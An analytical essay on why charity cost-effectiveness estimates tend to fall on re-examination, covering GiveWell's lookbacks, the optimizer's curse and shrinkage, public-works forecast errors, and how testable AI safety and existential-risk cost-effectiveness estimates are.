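What GiveWell should do next depends on whether its errors come from bias or noise. If its estimates were all 50% too high, it could divide each one by 1.5. It can't correct noise this way, because nobody knows in advance which estimates are too high. Alex Cohen recalls that New Incentives was close to GiveWell's funding bar when staff were deciding whether to fund it. The grant turned out about twice as good as predicted, but a slightly more pessimistic guess about any one input might have led GiveWell to turn it down.

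### What a lookback can miss

Most of these re-estimates still come from models. GiveWell can observe what New Incentives spent and how many children it enrolled, but did not count deaths. The estimate of 7,900 also relies on an older trial for the effect of the payments on vaccination and on other research for the effect of vaccines on mortality.

If the same mistake is in both the prediction and the re-estimate, it therefore goes unnoticed. GiveWell assumed in 2020 that vaccines prevent 57% of the relevant deaths, and it now assumes 55%. If the truth were 28%, both estimates would be about twice as high as they should be, and the revision factor would still be 1.85. Similarly, the vitamin A lookback included no new evidence on how much supplements reduce deaths. A revision factor near 1 may mean that the prediction was right or that nobody has rechecked the part that was wrong.

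Lookbacks can also contain ordinary errors. GiveWell's first summary, published on 9 July 2025, said that its $120 million for New Incentives had averted or would avert about 27,000 deaths. On 21 July, GiveWell found that it had calculated this using the costs it expected when it made the grants, instead of the actual costs as intended. Correcting this raised the estimate to about 45,000. GiveWell also decided that the comparison had been misleading, because it included money that New Incentives hadn't spent and infants it hadn't yet enrolled, so it narrowed the lookback to the first $17 million.

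GiveWell found the error partly by luck. An outside critic had questioned the numbers, which led staff to look again, although GiveWell says the criticism was unrelated to the error. Staff noticed that New Incentives had just announced reaching its five millionth infant, while GiveWell's figures implied it would reach six million by the end of 2026. Unlike most of the mistakes in the DCP2 spreadsheet, this error had made the programme look worse than it was.

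GiveWell now uses large language models for some of this checking. Its staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to help analyse the DRC survey data, and used AI to process the interview transcripts. Staff still had to check the DRC analysis extensively. They also ask Claude, GPT and Gemini to look for flaws in GiveWell's models. Cohen said in GiveWell's June 2026 webinar that these tools had become much better at spotting potential flaws, but he gave no figures for how many turn out to be real. Analysis now takes less staff time, which is one reason GiveWell can attempt lookbacks it previously lacked the staff for.

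### Larger samples from development and public works

The World Bank has compared predictions with later estimates for far longer. Before it lends money for a road or an irrigation scheme, its staff often estimate the economic rate of return, roughly the yearly gain to the country as a percentage of the project's cost. They estimate it again when the project is finished. Pohl and Mihaljek (1992), in *Project Evaluation and Uncertainty in Practice*, analysed 1,015 such projects. The average estimate was 22% at the start and 16% on completion.

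A rate of return isn't quite the same as good done per dollar, but we can roughly convert it. If a project costs $100 and pays out the same amount every year for 20 years, a 22% return requires about $22.40 a year and a 16% return about $16.90, which gives a revision factor of 0.75. An average over 1,015 projects is about 14 times as precise as an average over five with the same scatter, so chance is a poor explanation for this drop. But the later figures are also partly forecasts, because most of a newly finished road's benefits are still to come.

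Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, studied 2,062 public works projects, including dams, railways, roads and power plants. On average, costs were 39% higher than forecast and benefits 6% lower. Dividing 0.94 by 1.39 gives a revision factor of about 0.68, though this is approximate because the two averages come from different sets of projects. For railways, costs were 40% higher than forecast and benefits 34% lower, giving a factor of about 0.47, compared with 0.77 for roads.

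These averages are close to GiveWell's 0.66, but this may be a coincidence, since the errors have different causes. In public works, the main problem is cost. GiveWell's grants mostly cost what it expected or less. New Incentives spent half as much per child as expected, Fortify Health came in well under budget, and the dispensers cost 92% of the projected amount in their first two years. (Weaker local currencies lowered costs in at least two of these cases, so the cases aren't fully independent.) The two large downward revisions were to the benefits, because fewer people used the chlorine and fewer children needed the vitamin A than expected. Correcting for cost overruns would remove most of the optimism in an average road forecast, but it would not have fixed either of these errors.

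## Why the most promising estimates tend to fall

Sinick thought the falls he saw at GiveWell had systematic causes. In his view, donors pick the highest estimates, which are the most likely to be too high, and analysts overlook many small risks and lean towards optimism. He also thought that other funders have usually taken the cheapest opportunities already. Each of these would make estimates fall on closer inspection, but in different programmes and by different amounts.

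### Picking the highest of ten

Suppose a donor estimates how good ten charities are, not knowing that they are all equally good. Her estimates are unbiased, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds lie within 1 unit of the truth. She gives to the charity with the highest estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) calculates that this estimate will be too high by 1.54 on average.

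The winner is the charity with the largest of the ten errors. That error is below zero only if all ten are, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance (0.5¹⁰). Each error has a 93.3% chance of being below 1.5, so all ten are below 1.5 only about half the time (0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5). The winner's average overestimate is 0.56 with two charities, 0.85 with three, and about 2 with thirty. The estimates for the other nine charities in the example are too low by 0.17 on average.

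Errors in cost-effectiveness estimates usually multiply, so it makes more sense to measure them as factors. If each estimate is typically too high or too low by a factor of two, the charity with the best estimate out of ten looks better than it is by a factor of about 2.9 (2^1.54). If all ten charities actually save a life for $4,000, the lowest estimate would be about $1,400.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that doesn't require the charities to be equally good. If A is the charity with the highest estimate and B is the one that is really best, then A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is at most as high as B's. A's error (its estimate minus its true value) is therefore at least as large as B's. B's error averages zero because which charity is best doesn't depend on the estimates, so A's average error can't be below zero.

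The overestimate shrinks when the options really differ, because the donor then picks the right one more often. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, she picks the best 73% of the time and overestimates her choice by 0.54 instead of 0.85. The original paper gave 0.22 for this case, less than half the correct figure. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, explain that a reader had spotted an error in their simulation.

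The curse is also weaker when estimates share the same errors. If GiveWell puts too high a value on preventing a child's death, every charity that prevents such deaths looks better, and none gains an advantage over the others. The curse is strongest when a donor compares estimates that different people built from different sources.

If selection explains the falls, estimates should fall for the programmes that people pick and rise slightly for those they pass over. Cash transfers fit this rather well, though they are only one case. GiveWell used them as a benchmark instead of choosing them for a high estimate, and its estimate of their cost-effectiveness tripled or quadrupled when it re-evaluated them.

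### Shrinking the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the estimate as one piece of evidence and combine it with a prior. The statistician Andrew Gelman writes in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) that an article he co-wrote, published a year after theirs, used the same kind of analysis. If both the true values and the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the formula is:

shrunk estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior

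w = (spread of true values)² ÷ [(spread of true values)² + (spread of errors)²]

Here "spread" means standard deviation. When the errors are small compared with the real differences between programmes, w is close to 1 and the estimate hardly changes. As the errors grow, w falls towards 0, until the donor should mostly ignore the estimate.

We apply the formula to the logarithm of cost-effectiveness, which is easiest to do by counting doublings. Suppose the typical health programme costs $16,000 per life saved, and programmes typically differ from this by a factor of four, or two doublings. Someone estimates that a new programme costs $1,000 per life saved, four doublings better than typical. If such estimates are usually accurate to within a factor of four, their errors have the same spread as the programmes, so w is 0.5. The adjusted estimate is then two doublings better than typical, or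 $4,000 per life saved.

| Typical error in the estimate | Weight w | Cost per life after shrinkage | Revision factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 0.80 | $1,700 | 0.57 |
| Factor of 4 | 0.50 | $4,000 | 0.25 |
| Factor of 8 | 0.31 | $6,800 | 0.15 |
| Factor of 16 | 0.20 | $9,200 | 0.11 |

These figures are medians. The programme in the second row is as likely to cost more than $4,000 per life saved as less, but the small chance that it is extremely effective raises the expected number of lives saved per dollar to about 1.6 times the median. A donor who wants to save the most lives on average should therefore treat it as costing about $2,500 per life.

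### When shrinkage changes the choice

If all the estimates are equally noisy and share a prior, shrinkage does not change their order. For a second programme with an estimate of $2,000 and the same fourfold error, shrinkage would raise the estimate to $5,700, which is still worse than $4,000. The donor should make the same choice but expect less from it. The correction affects her decision only if she also has a fixed bar, as GiveWell does, or is deciding how much to give.

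If one estimate is noisier than another, adjusting for the noise can reverse their ranking. If the $1,000 estimate has a typical error of a factor of eight, it rises to $6,800 after adjustment. If the $2,000 estimate has a typical error of a factor of two, it rises only to about $3,000 and becomes the better choice.

The blogger titotal simulated this in *The best cause will disappoint you*, using 30 programmes whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. The estimates for fifteen "grounded" programmes had errors of 50 lives, and those for fifteen "speculative" ones had errors of 200. A donor who chose the highest raw estimate picked a speculative programme 93% of the time, usually wrongly. She would have saved nearly twice as many lives by always choosing the grounded programme with the highest estimate. After shrinkage, which multiplied the grounded estimates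 by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2, the donor picked a grounded programme 90% of the time.

That result depends on true cost-effectiveness varying equally within both kinds of programme. If the speculative programmes had also varied four times as much in their true cost-effectiveness, both kinds would have had a weight of 0.8, and some of the very high estimates would have been accurate.

When nobody knows which estimates are noisy, an extreme figure is itself a reason to suspect noise. A comment under *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu, who found that choosing the top performer can be a predictable mistake if reliability varies enough between options.

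GiveWell doesn't make a separate correction for the curse. According to titotal, GiveWell finds the necessary quantities too hard to estimate and thinks its scrutiny of each programme already reduces the problem. Some of its discounts, such as the one for deworming, serve the same purpose as shrinkage, so applying both in full would count the same doubt twice. Still, titotal worries that GiveWell treats two estimates as equally good even when one remains much less certain after the same scrutiny.

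### Karnofsky and Lewis

Karnofsky made the case to donors for shrinkage in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He criticised a common defence of a rough estimate, which is that it is as likely to be too low as too high, and that the charity would look excellent even if it wasted most of its money.

One of Karnofsky's examples came from MacAskill's 2010 defence of Deworm the World, a charity that spent about 74% of its money on deworming programmes. MacAskill assumed that the rest achieved nothing, which raised DCP2's estimate from $3.40 per DALY to $4.60, still one of the lowest costs in the report. His adjustment allowed for an error of a factor of 1.35, but a month after Karnofsky's post, GiveWell reported that DCP2's original figure of $3.41 was wrong by a factor of 96.

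Karnofsky objected that people choose such allowances by feel. The right discount depends on how noisy the estimate is, how firm the prior is, and how far the estimate is from the prior. He liked the method of the website BeerAdvocate, which ranked beers by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the average rating, to each beer's real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

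He also considered an extreme case in which the value of most actions is close to zero, with a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims an action is worth X, with an error of about X. The formula then gives an expected value of X ÷ (X² + 1). A claim of 1 shrinks to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1, and a claim of 100 to 0.01, so above 1, a larger claim should lead us to expect a smaller value.

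Gregory Lewis (2014) found this implausible in *Expected value estimates you can take (somewhat) literally* and dismissed it, I think rightly, as a product of the assumptions.

If the error grows in proportion to the claim, a claim of enormous good is also evidence of possible enormous harm. On a logarithmic scale, where a typical error is a constant factor, a larger claim always has a higher expected value after adjustment. The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on Karnofsky's post, agreed that estimates need adjusting but thought Karnofsky had used the wrong distribution for such extreme cases.

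Lewis tried to calculate a discount for bed nets, starting from an old GiveWell estimate of $45 per DALY. He guessed that GiveWell's estimates captured 90% of the real variation between programmes. He converted the $45 to 2,222 DALYs per $100,000, took the logarithm (3.347), multiplied it by 0.9 and converted the result back, which gave $97 per DALY. With 80% instead of 90%, he got $210.

The answer depends on the unit. If Lewis had counted DALYs per $1,000, the same steps would have given $61 per DALY, and if he had counted DALYs per $1 million, they would have given $122. Multiplying a logarithm by 0.9 moves it towards zero, which in his units means one DALY per $100,000, so the choice of unit acts as a prior. If we instead use DCP2's median of about $200 per DALY as the prior, a weight of 0.9 raises the $45 estimate only to $52. Lewis knew he had no figure for the average programme's cost-effectiveness,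 but thought this would hardly matter for an estimate far above the average.

### How far programmes really differ

The weight in the formula depends on how much programmes truly differ in cost-effectiveness, but published lists contain only estimates. In a 2013 paper that helped to start the effective altruism movement, Ord used DCP2's list of about 100 interventions to show how much the choice of programme matters. By the list's estimates, the best were around 10,000 times as cost-effective as the worst and 50 times as cost-effective as the median.

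Some of that spread was error. Deworming came second in the report because its published cost was $3.41 per DALY, or 293 DALYs averted per $1,000. The corrected cost was $326 per DALY, which reduces the figure to 3 DALYs per $1,000, below the list's median of 5.

If errors are unrelated to true values, their variances (squared standard deviations) add up on a logarithmic scale. By Berger's count, DCP2's estimates had a standard deviation of roughly a factor of ten. Nobody knows the typical error, but it makes a great difference:

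| If the typical error is | True spread | Weight w | "50 times the median" shrinks to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | Factor of 7.6 | 0.77 | 21 times |
| Factor of 5 | Factor of 5.2 | 0.51 | 7 times |
| Factor of 8 | Factor of 2.7 | 0.18 | 2 times |

Benjamin Todd looked for the same pattern in other data in *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness* (2023), written for the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours. He found it in most of the large datasets, which cover health, education, social policy and climate change. The top 2.5% of interventions were roughly 20 to 200 times as cost-effective as the median. Giving What We Can no longer relies on DCP2's exact figures, but its *A discussion of the data on cost-effectiveness comparisons* cites this repeated pattern as a reason to be confident that programmes differ greatly.

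The repetition is weaker evidence than it looks, because every one of these lists contains errors, which widen the spread of its estimates. The estimates in a British set of education programmes, based mostly on combined results from many studies, had a much narrower spread. The top 2.5% of programmes were only 2.2 times as cost-effective as the mean. But the set also covers a smaller variety of programmes, so we can't credit the whole difference to better measurement.

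Todd thought that people in effective altruism had overstated how much programmes differ in effectiveness. A donor who picks at random can expect the mean, which is much higher than the median because a few excellent programmes pull it up. In DCP2 the top 2.5% averted about 250 DALYs per $1,000, which is 52 times the median but only 11 times the mean. In *Data on how much solutions differ in effectiveness*, a summary of his findings, he adds that the top estimates partly reflect chance errors that inflate them. Allowing for this, he put the best measurable programmes at 3 to 10 times the mean. He guessed that programmes whose effects nobody can measure in advance vary more, by another factor of 2 to 10.

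Wide variation in cost-effectiveness among charities justifies more trust in a high estimate, but less in a charity that nobody has examined. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, David Barry took $100 per life saved as DCP2's figure for schistosomiasis treatment and assumed that only 5% of charities in the field could match it. If the middle 95% of charities spanned a factor of 10 in cost-effectiveness, the typical one would cost about $260 per life saved. If they spanned a factor of 10,000, it would cost about $4,500.

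### When there is no prior to use

Chris Smith, who ran GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness analyses for most of his two and a half years there, thinks the formula is less useful than it appears. In *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), he accepts that the curse is real and serious, but argues that to set the prior properly, a donor needs a record of many past estimates and what the programmes achieved, which doesn't exist for most philanthropy. Luke Muehlhauser had called the Bayesian solution "straightforward" in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, but Smith thinks it replaces a hard problem with one that is at least as hard.

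He thinks inventing a prior doesn't help. If asked how likely scientists are to emulate a whole brain on a computer in his lifetime, he might say 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settle on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise. Using such a number in a formula makes the result look better founded than it is. He would prefer donors to compare several unrelated models and favour projects whose results they can observe.

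Karnofsky had conceded much of this. He thought people could rarely make the adjustment with an explicit calculation, and he preferred to state his intuition openly. Chris Smith replied that this is ordinary good judgement and that calling it Bayesian is misleading, but that part of the dispute is mostly about a name. In practice, a donor who ranks programmes by their raw estimates is in effect giving every estimate a weight of 1, and a lack of data doesn't justify that weight.

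Some of the data do exist in global health. GiveWell's five lookback factors vary around their average by a factor of about 2.5. This probably understates the error in GiveWell's predictions, because the re-estimates share many of the same assumptions. Lewis also suggested comparing two independent sets of estimates for the same programmes. The more closely the sets agree, the less of the spread within each set can be noise.

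### Many small losses

Selection inflates the estimates that donors choose, whereas overlooked risks would inflate all estimates. When Sinick thought of something that could go wrong with bed nets, he would decide it was unlikely and forget about it. He did this many times before he realised that the risks added up. Fathers might take nets from pregnant women and sell them, families might use nets for fishing or hang them badly, and mosquitoes might become resistant to the insecticide.

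If twenty independent problems each reduce the remaining expected benefit by 5%, 36% of the original benefit is left (0.95²⁰), even though an analyst could reasonably have left any one of them out of the model.

Analysts leave out small benefits too, such as the support that a child who avoids malaria may later give relatives. Ten losses of 5% and ten gains of 5% would together leave 97.5% of the original value. Adding one overlooked benefit, the gains to neighbours, nearly doubled GiveWell's estimate for cash transfers.

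There is some reason to expect more losses than gains. A charity's plan is a series of steps that all have to work, and whoever wrote it has probably remembered the main benefits. Most of what the plan omits will then be ways for a step to fail. This argument doesn't cover side effects outside the plan, such as the gains to neighbours that GiveWell found.

GiveWell's model of mosquito nets in Uganda suggests that the overall loss from adjustments can be small. Together, the adjustments remove about a third of the benefit per dollar, as much as the adjustment for displacing other funders removes on its own. The other adjustments seem to roughly cancel each other out.

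If omitted risks were the main cause, estimates would fall most when an analyst first turned a simple calculation into a detailed model, and later revisions would be smaller.

### Optimism and interest

People who run a programme tend to believe in it, and they often supply the numbers. Development Media International, for example, expected far more from its radio campaign than GiveWell did. Karnofsky also argued that if donors simply gave to the charity with the highest estimate, a charity would do best to announce that it worked on the most cost-effective programme and disclose nothing that might show it was achieving less.

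If this explanation is right, estimates will depend on who makes them. An outsider examining the same programme at the same time should get a lower figure, much as the Canadian reviewers of cancer drugs nearly always shortened the period of benefit. Outsiders can be hopeful too, as GiveWell was about deworming when it examined DCP2.

Optimism distorts the ranking of programmes when it inflates some estimates more than others. The programmes with the most exaggerated estimates tend to rank too high, and selection makes this worse because donors notice the highest figures. Relying on instinct instead of a spreadsheet doesn't avoid the problem, as titotal points out, because a donor's sense of which charity is best can be just as wrong.

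### Competition among funders

If a programme really could save lives for $200 each, a government or a large foundation would probably have paid for it already. A new donor who finds such an estimate should suspect that it is wrong, that something prevents the programme from growing, or that her money would replace someone else's. Sinick reported that GiveWell had found more competition from other funders than it expected.

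Falls from this cause should show up in the estimate of what would have happened anyway, as part of the fall for vitamin A in Nigeria did.

The argument is weaker where few funders want the same thing, as MacAskill pointed out in reply to Sinick, citing animal welfare and the far future. Even in global health, donors rarely see what their money achieves, so good opportunities can go unfunded for years. GiveWell still finds some that look very cheap, such as vitamin A in Niger at $953 per life saved, though picking the lowest estimates would also turn up figures like this by chance.

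### Looking only for faults

These explanations all assume that the original estimates were too high. But even if the estimates were right on average, reviewers who looked only for errors that inflated them could produce the same pattern of downward revisions.

Suppose a model contains ten mistakes, each worth a factor of 1.2. Five make the programme look better and five make it look worse, so they cancel out and the estimate is correct. A sceptic searches for the mistakes that make the programme look better and finds three. Correcting them reduces the estimate to 58% of the correct figure (1 ÷ 1.2³), even though the model now contains fewer mistakes.

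Sinick defended his expectation of further falls by pointing out that nearly all the revisions so far had been downward. But by his own account he had not searched hard for good surprises, and if he and his colleagues had mostly been looking for faults, they would have seen this pattern anyway.

But a donor should become more confident in a charity when a check finds fewer faults than she expected. Suppose a charity claims to save a life for $1,000, and she expects from experience that a thorough check will triple that figure. She should already believe that the true cost is about $3,000. If the check raises the estimate only to $1,500, she should think the charity is twice as cost-effective as she did before, even though the published estimate has become worse.

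This may apply to the Against Malaria Foundation in 2012, when Sinick's check raised its estimated cost per life saved by 44%. He still thought bed nets had stood up to scrutiny unusually well compared with everything else he had examined at GiveWell. A donor who had expected a much larger increase should have become more enthusiastic about nets.

One way to test for one-sided scrutiny is to look at checks made regardless of how good the original estimate looked. The World Bank re-estimated the returns on its finished projects whether or not anyone suspected a problem, and value per dollar still fell by about a quarter on average. One-sided scrutiny is a poor explanation for that drop, but a better one for why the best-known corrections, such as the one to DCP2, are so much larger.

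## What can be checked in an AI safety estimate

People found the errors in global health estimates because they could compare the estimates with something else, such as official disease statistics or a second survey. How far that is possible for an AI safety estimate depends on which part of it is wrong. Any cost-effectiveness estimate has four layers:

- The arithmetic is the formulas and the copied numbers. Anyone who has the file can check it. DCP2's deworming figure failed here.
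- The inputs are numbers that describe the world, such as the price of a net or the share of families who use chlorine. Checking them takes measurement.
- The mechanism is the claim that a programme changes something, and by how much. Checking it takes a comparison between people who got the programme and similar people who didn't.
- The outcome is what one particular grant achieved. Checking it takes data from afterwards, which is what GiveWell's lookbacks try to collect.

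Testability is how far each layer can be checked against evidence. The table compares nets in Uganda with a research workshop that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, modelled in 2023.

| Layer | Bed nets in Uganda | AI safety workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Anyone can rerun the published model | Anyone can rerun the published code |
| Inputs | Accounts and surveys give the cost, net use and death rate | Accounts give the cost, but the extra research it leads to is mostly a guess |
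| Mechanism | Randomised trials show that nets prevent deaths | No trial links extra research to a lower risk of catastrophe |
| Outcome | Surveys can look for a fall in child deaths | Nobody can observe a catastrophe that didn't happen |

Both kinds of estimate contain value judgements, such as how many units of income a child's life is worth. These fall outside all four layers because no evidence could correct them.

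### Eight lives per dollar

An early AI safety estimate, and one of the most extreme, came from Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). She said at the 2009 Singularity Summit that $100 given to the institute would save something like 800 lives, which is about 12.5 cents per life. The New Atlantis, which covered the event live, gives the title of her talk as "How much it matters to know what matters: A back-of-the-envelope calculation".

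Salamon told her audience not to trust the calculation too much, because it contained many simplifications and estimated figures. Critics later quoted the number without the warning. A defender compared that number with GiveWell's estimate for VillageReach from the same year.

About 6.8 billion people were alive in 2009. If the estimate of eight lives per dollar counts only them, each million dollars must lower the chance of human extinction by about 0.12 percentage points (8 million ÷ 6.8 billion). At that rate, $85 million would eliminate a 10% risk, so the rate could apply only to the first donations unless the whole problem was remarkably cheap to solve. If the estimate also counts people not yet born, a much smaller reduction in risk would give the same figure.

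The world's population is an input that anyone can look up. The figure of 0.12 percentage points is an estimate about the mechanism, and no one in 2009 could have checked by measurement whether the true number was a thousand times smaller.

The talk prompted others to try. The post *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity* assigns a 20% chance to intelligence turning out to be conceptually clean and developing fast, 60% to it being messy and developing slowly, and 20% to everything else. These are one person's guesses, and someone else could start from the opposite ones without making an identifiable mistake.

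### Research years

The Center for AI Safety's models avoid the hardest step by stopping before it. They measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years, meaning years of AI safety research weighted by such things as the researcher's ability and the relevance of the topic. They count only research that would not have happened otherwise. Some of the results, for events and prizes aimed at people who already work in machine learning, are:

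| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Detection Challenge (a prize) | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Social event at NeurIPS, a large conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize for research on power-averse AI (hypothetical) | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |

The social event comes out at $35 per research year, about 74 times as cost-effective as the Trojan Detection Challenge. Ignoring the adjustments for quality, the world would gain 150 research years if the event persuaded ten people to spend 15 years each on AI safety instead of something else. That isn't impossible, but the best figure on a list of rough estimates deserves the suspicion that GiveWell had about the $3.41 estimate for deworming.

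In this case a researcher could test the suspicion by following the people who attended, comparing them with similar people who didn't, and counting how many in each group went into AI safety. The comparison would be imperfect, because those who attend are probably more interested in the field already, but it could distinguish an effect of 150 research years from one of 5.

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers an undergraduate course, a university group, research stipends and the Atlas Fellowship. The modellers say that most of their assumptions are second-hand and were made after "a short moment of thought". They then adjusted the assumptions to be consistent with each other and to reflect the differing beliefs of the centre's staff and outside practitioners. They had not discussed the numbers for the Atlas Fellowship with the fellowship's key organisers.

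The code for *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* is public, so readers can check the arithmetic, which they could not do for DCP2's deworming figure in 2006. In the comments, a reader who had run the code asked where a tenfold factor came from, since the average for researchers' ability came out at one in every model.

Converting research years into lives saved requires an estimate of how much each research year lowers the risk of extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 research years would lower the risk by one percentage point. Each research year then lowers it by one in a million, which is equivalent to saving 8,000 of the 8 billion people now alive. The workshop bought research years at about $306 each, so it saved a life for about 4 cents. If research is a thousand times less useful than that, the workshop saved a life for $38, and if it is a million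 times less useful, for $38,000. The workshop is far more cost-effective than bed nets at the first two figures and far less at the third. The accounts, the attendance and the code are the same in all three cases, so checking them can't show which figure is right.

### Taking an estimate apart

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works on how to compare charitable causes, does include this last step. In 2023 Rethink Priorities released a software tool for comparing spending on global health, animal welfare and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse). Users can change every number. The default settings for an AI safety project included these:

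| Number | Default | Layer | What would check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money spent | Depends on the project | Input | Accounts |
| Chance that the project has no effect | 97.3% | Mechanism | Results of hundreds of similar projects |
| Chance that an effect, if there is one, is good | 70% | Mechanism | The same, with a way to tell good effects from bad |
| Size of a bad effect compared with a good one | 30% | Mechanism | No known method |
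| How long humanity lasts and how fast it spreads through space | Chosen by the user | Input | Nothing available today |

Together, the three percentages make the project worth about 1.6% of what it would be worth if it were certain to succeed. It has a 2.7% chance of doing anything, and when it does, the average result is 0.61 times a good effect (0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3).

The estimated value is very sensitive to small changes in belief. If the chance of no effect is 99.73% instead of 97.3%, the value falls tenfold. Someone who thinks the project will almost certainly achieve nothing could choose either number, but the first means that 1 project in 370 has an effect and the second means 1 in 37. If an effect is as likely to be bad as good, the value falls by 43%. If bad effects are also as large as good ones, it falls to zero. Even with the default numbers, most of the tool's settings for donors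 who dislike risk gave a negative value.

Nobody seriously doubts that giving out mosquito nets prevents more deaths than it causes, even though nets can do harm, for instance when people fish with them. In an AI safety estimate, by contrast, whether the work does more good than harm is one of the model's uncertain inputs.

One commenter on *Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model* wished the modellers had written down predictions of its results beforehand. The commenter wrote that it was easy to think afterwards that the size of the future would obviously dominate the results for existential risk. Recording predictions would show where the model had changed anyone's mind, but it would not test the model against real outcomes.

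### Newer estimates

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a fund that uses a successor to this model to divide donations between causes. The fund had distributed more than $700,000 by the end of its first round, which is described in Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*. The model runs thousands to millions of simulations for each recipient and scores the results under 14 sets of moral and empirical beliefs, some of which exclude the far future.

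Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* lists the split of total extinction risk between AI, biological weapons and nuclear war among the things the organisation is least sure of. Small changes in this split can move significant parts of the budget. The organisation also has to assume how much any project can reduce these risks. It is therefore less confident in how it divides money among funds for catastrophic risks than in its other allocations.

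The model also reduces the value of everything except AI work by 40%, to account for the chance that advances in AI will make other charitable work pointless or that a catastrophe will cut its benefits short. When a reader asked where the 40% came from, a staff member replied that it did not rest on a rigorous model. He had informally asked several people, including some at AI companies, and combined their answers with his own judgement. A formal survey might replace this estimate. GiveWell's 13% for deworming also rests partly on judgement, but GiveWell had dozens of trials to draw on.

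The precise discount matters little in this model. Raising it from 40% to 90% would not move much more money to AI safety, because the allocation also depends on attitudes to risk and on how quickly each fund runs out of good projects. An estimator would do better to refine other parts of the model.

Economists have instead asked how much a reduction in risk is worth. Charles Jones's *Reducing A.I.’s Existential Risk* starts from the value American agencies put on a life when setting safety rules, about $10 million or more. At $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. Using an earlier model of the same kind, Jones and two colleagues found that society would pay 28% of a year's GDP to avoid the deaths from Covid-19, assuming the disease would kill 0.44% of people.

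This gives a ceiling on spending but little information about what the spending would achieve, which depends on how effectively the money reduces risk. That effectiveness is again part of the mechanism. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* also objects that GiveWell's charities save a life for about $5,000, 2,000 times less than the $10 million. A donor who can save a life at that price shouldn't pay $10 million to do it.

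Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves, on average, 80 million of the people now alive. Saving that many people with nets, at $5,000 each, would cost $400 billion if a donor could buy nets without limit at that rate. AI safety work is therefore more cost-effective than nets if it lowers the risk by one percentage point for less than $400 billion. By one recent estimate, it can lower existential risk by one in a million for $1.2 million, or $12 billion per percentage point. At that rate, AI safety work would save a life for $150, making it about 33 times as cost-effective as nets, even counting only people now alive.

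Few such figures exist for individual organisations. In September 2025, contributors to the discussion *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* gave reasons why nobody publishes comparable ratings of AI safety charities. One wrote that nobody had made a certain kind of estimate, but withdrew the remark after a reader pointed to 2021 work by Nuño Sempere, a forecaster and researcher. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, said in the discussion that it uses cost-effectiveness estimates, though its methods differ from GiveWell's.

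In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, Sempere also reviews the ways a funder might decide how much to pay for a reduction in existential risk. He rates randomised trials as impossible and natural experiments as unlikely, which are the methods researchers used to test nets, vitamin A and seasonal migration. He rates estimating the reduction in risk directly as feasible "with effort", but recommends it only with a "maybe".

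### Corrections on one side of the comparison

GiveWell links to five earlier versions of its page on how it estimates impact, going back to 2021, so readers can trace what changed. Rethink Priorities keeps a log of improvements and errors, and its known corrections show which numbers outsiders can challenge.

In November 2023 Rethink Priorities reran a model in a report on existential risk because the figures for malaria had changed. In 2026 a reader asked how the organisation had arrived at a range of 3.6 to 22 hens helped per dollar by campaigns against cages. Laura Duffy, who works on the model, found a typing error and changed 22 to 29. The reader also argued that the model overstated what an extra dollar to GiveWell achieves, because it used the average value of GiveWell's 2025 grants. Duffy agreed that this was quite possible and said her team would look into it.

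All these corrections concern people with malaria, hens, or GiveWell's grants. The reader could make his argument because Animal Charity Evaluators had published an estimate for the hens and GiveWell had published its funding bar. Nobody has comparable data on how much an AI safety grant lowers the risk of extinction. A model that compares causes will therefore tend to become more accurate about global health while its numbers for AI safety stay the same, and people could easily mistake the lack of corrections for a sign that those numbers are reliable.

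### Thorstad's recalculations

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) is the closest thing to a set of revisions for existential risk estimates. It reworks several published calculations about biological weapons and extinction in general. None of these calculations is about AI, but AI safety estimates that count future generations rely on the same steps.

He criticizes, among others, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's 2017 estimate for protection against biological catastrophes. They imagined spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of such a catastrophe by 1% of its current level. They assumed that Earth would otherwise have a population of 10 billion for a million years, which makes 10¹⁶ years of life.

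Thorstad changed the estimate to allow for all the other things that might kill everyone, and to assume that the money reduces the risk only in this century instead of in every century to come. If the total risk is 20% per century, humanity lasts about five more centuries on average. Each catastrophe prevented then saves about five centuries of life instead of 10,000, so the cost per life-year rises 2,000-fold. If the total risk is 1% per century, humanity lasts about 100 centuries and the cost rises 100-fold.

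| Method for estimating biological risk | Original cost per life-year | With 20% total risk per century | With 1% total risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | $0.125–$0.50 | $250–$1,000 | $25–$50 |
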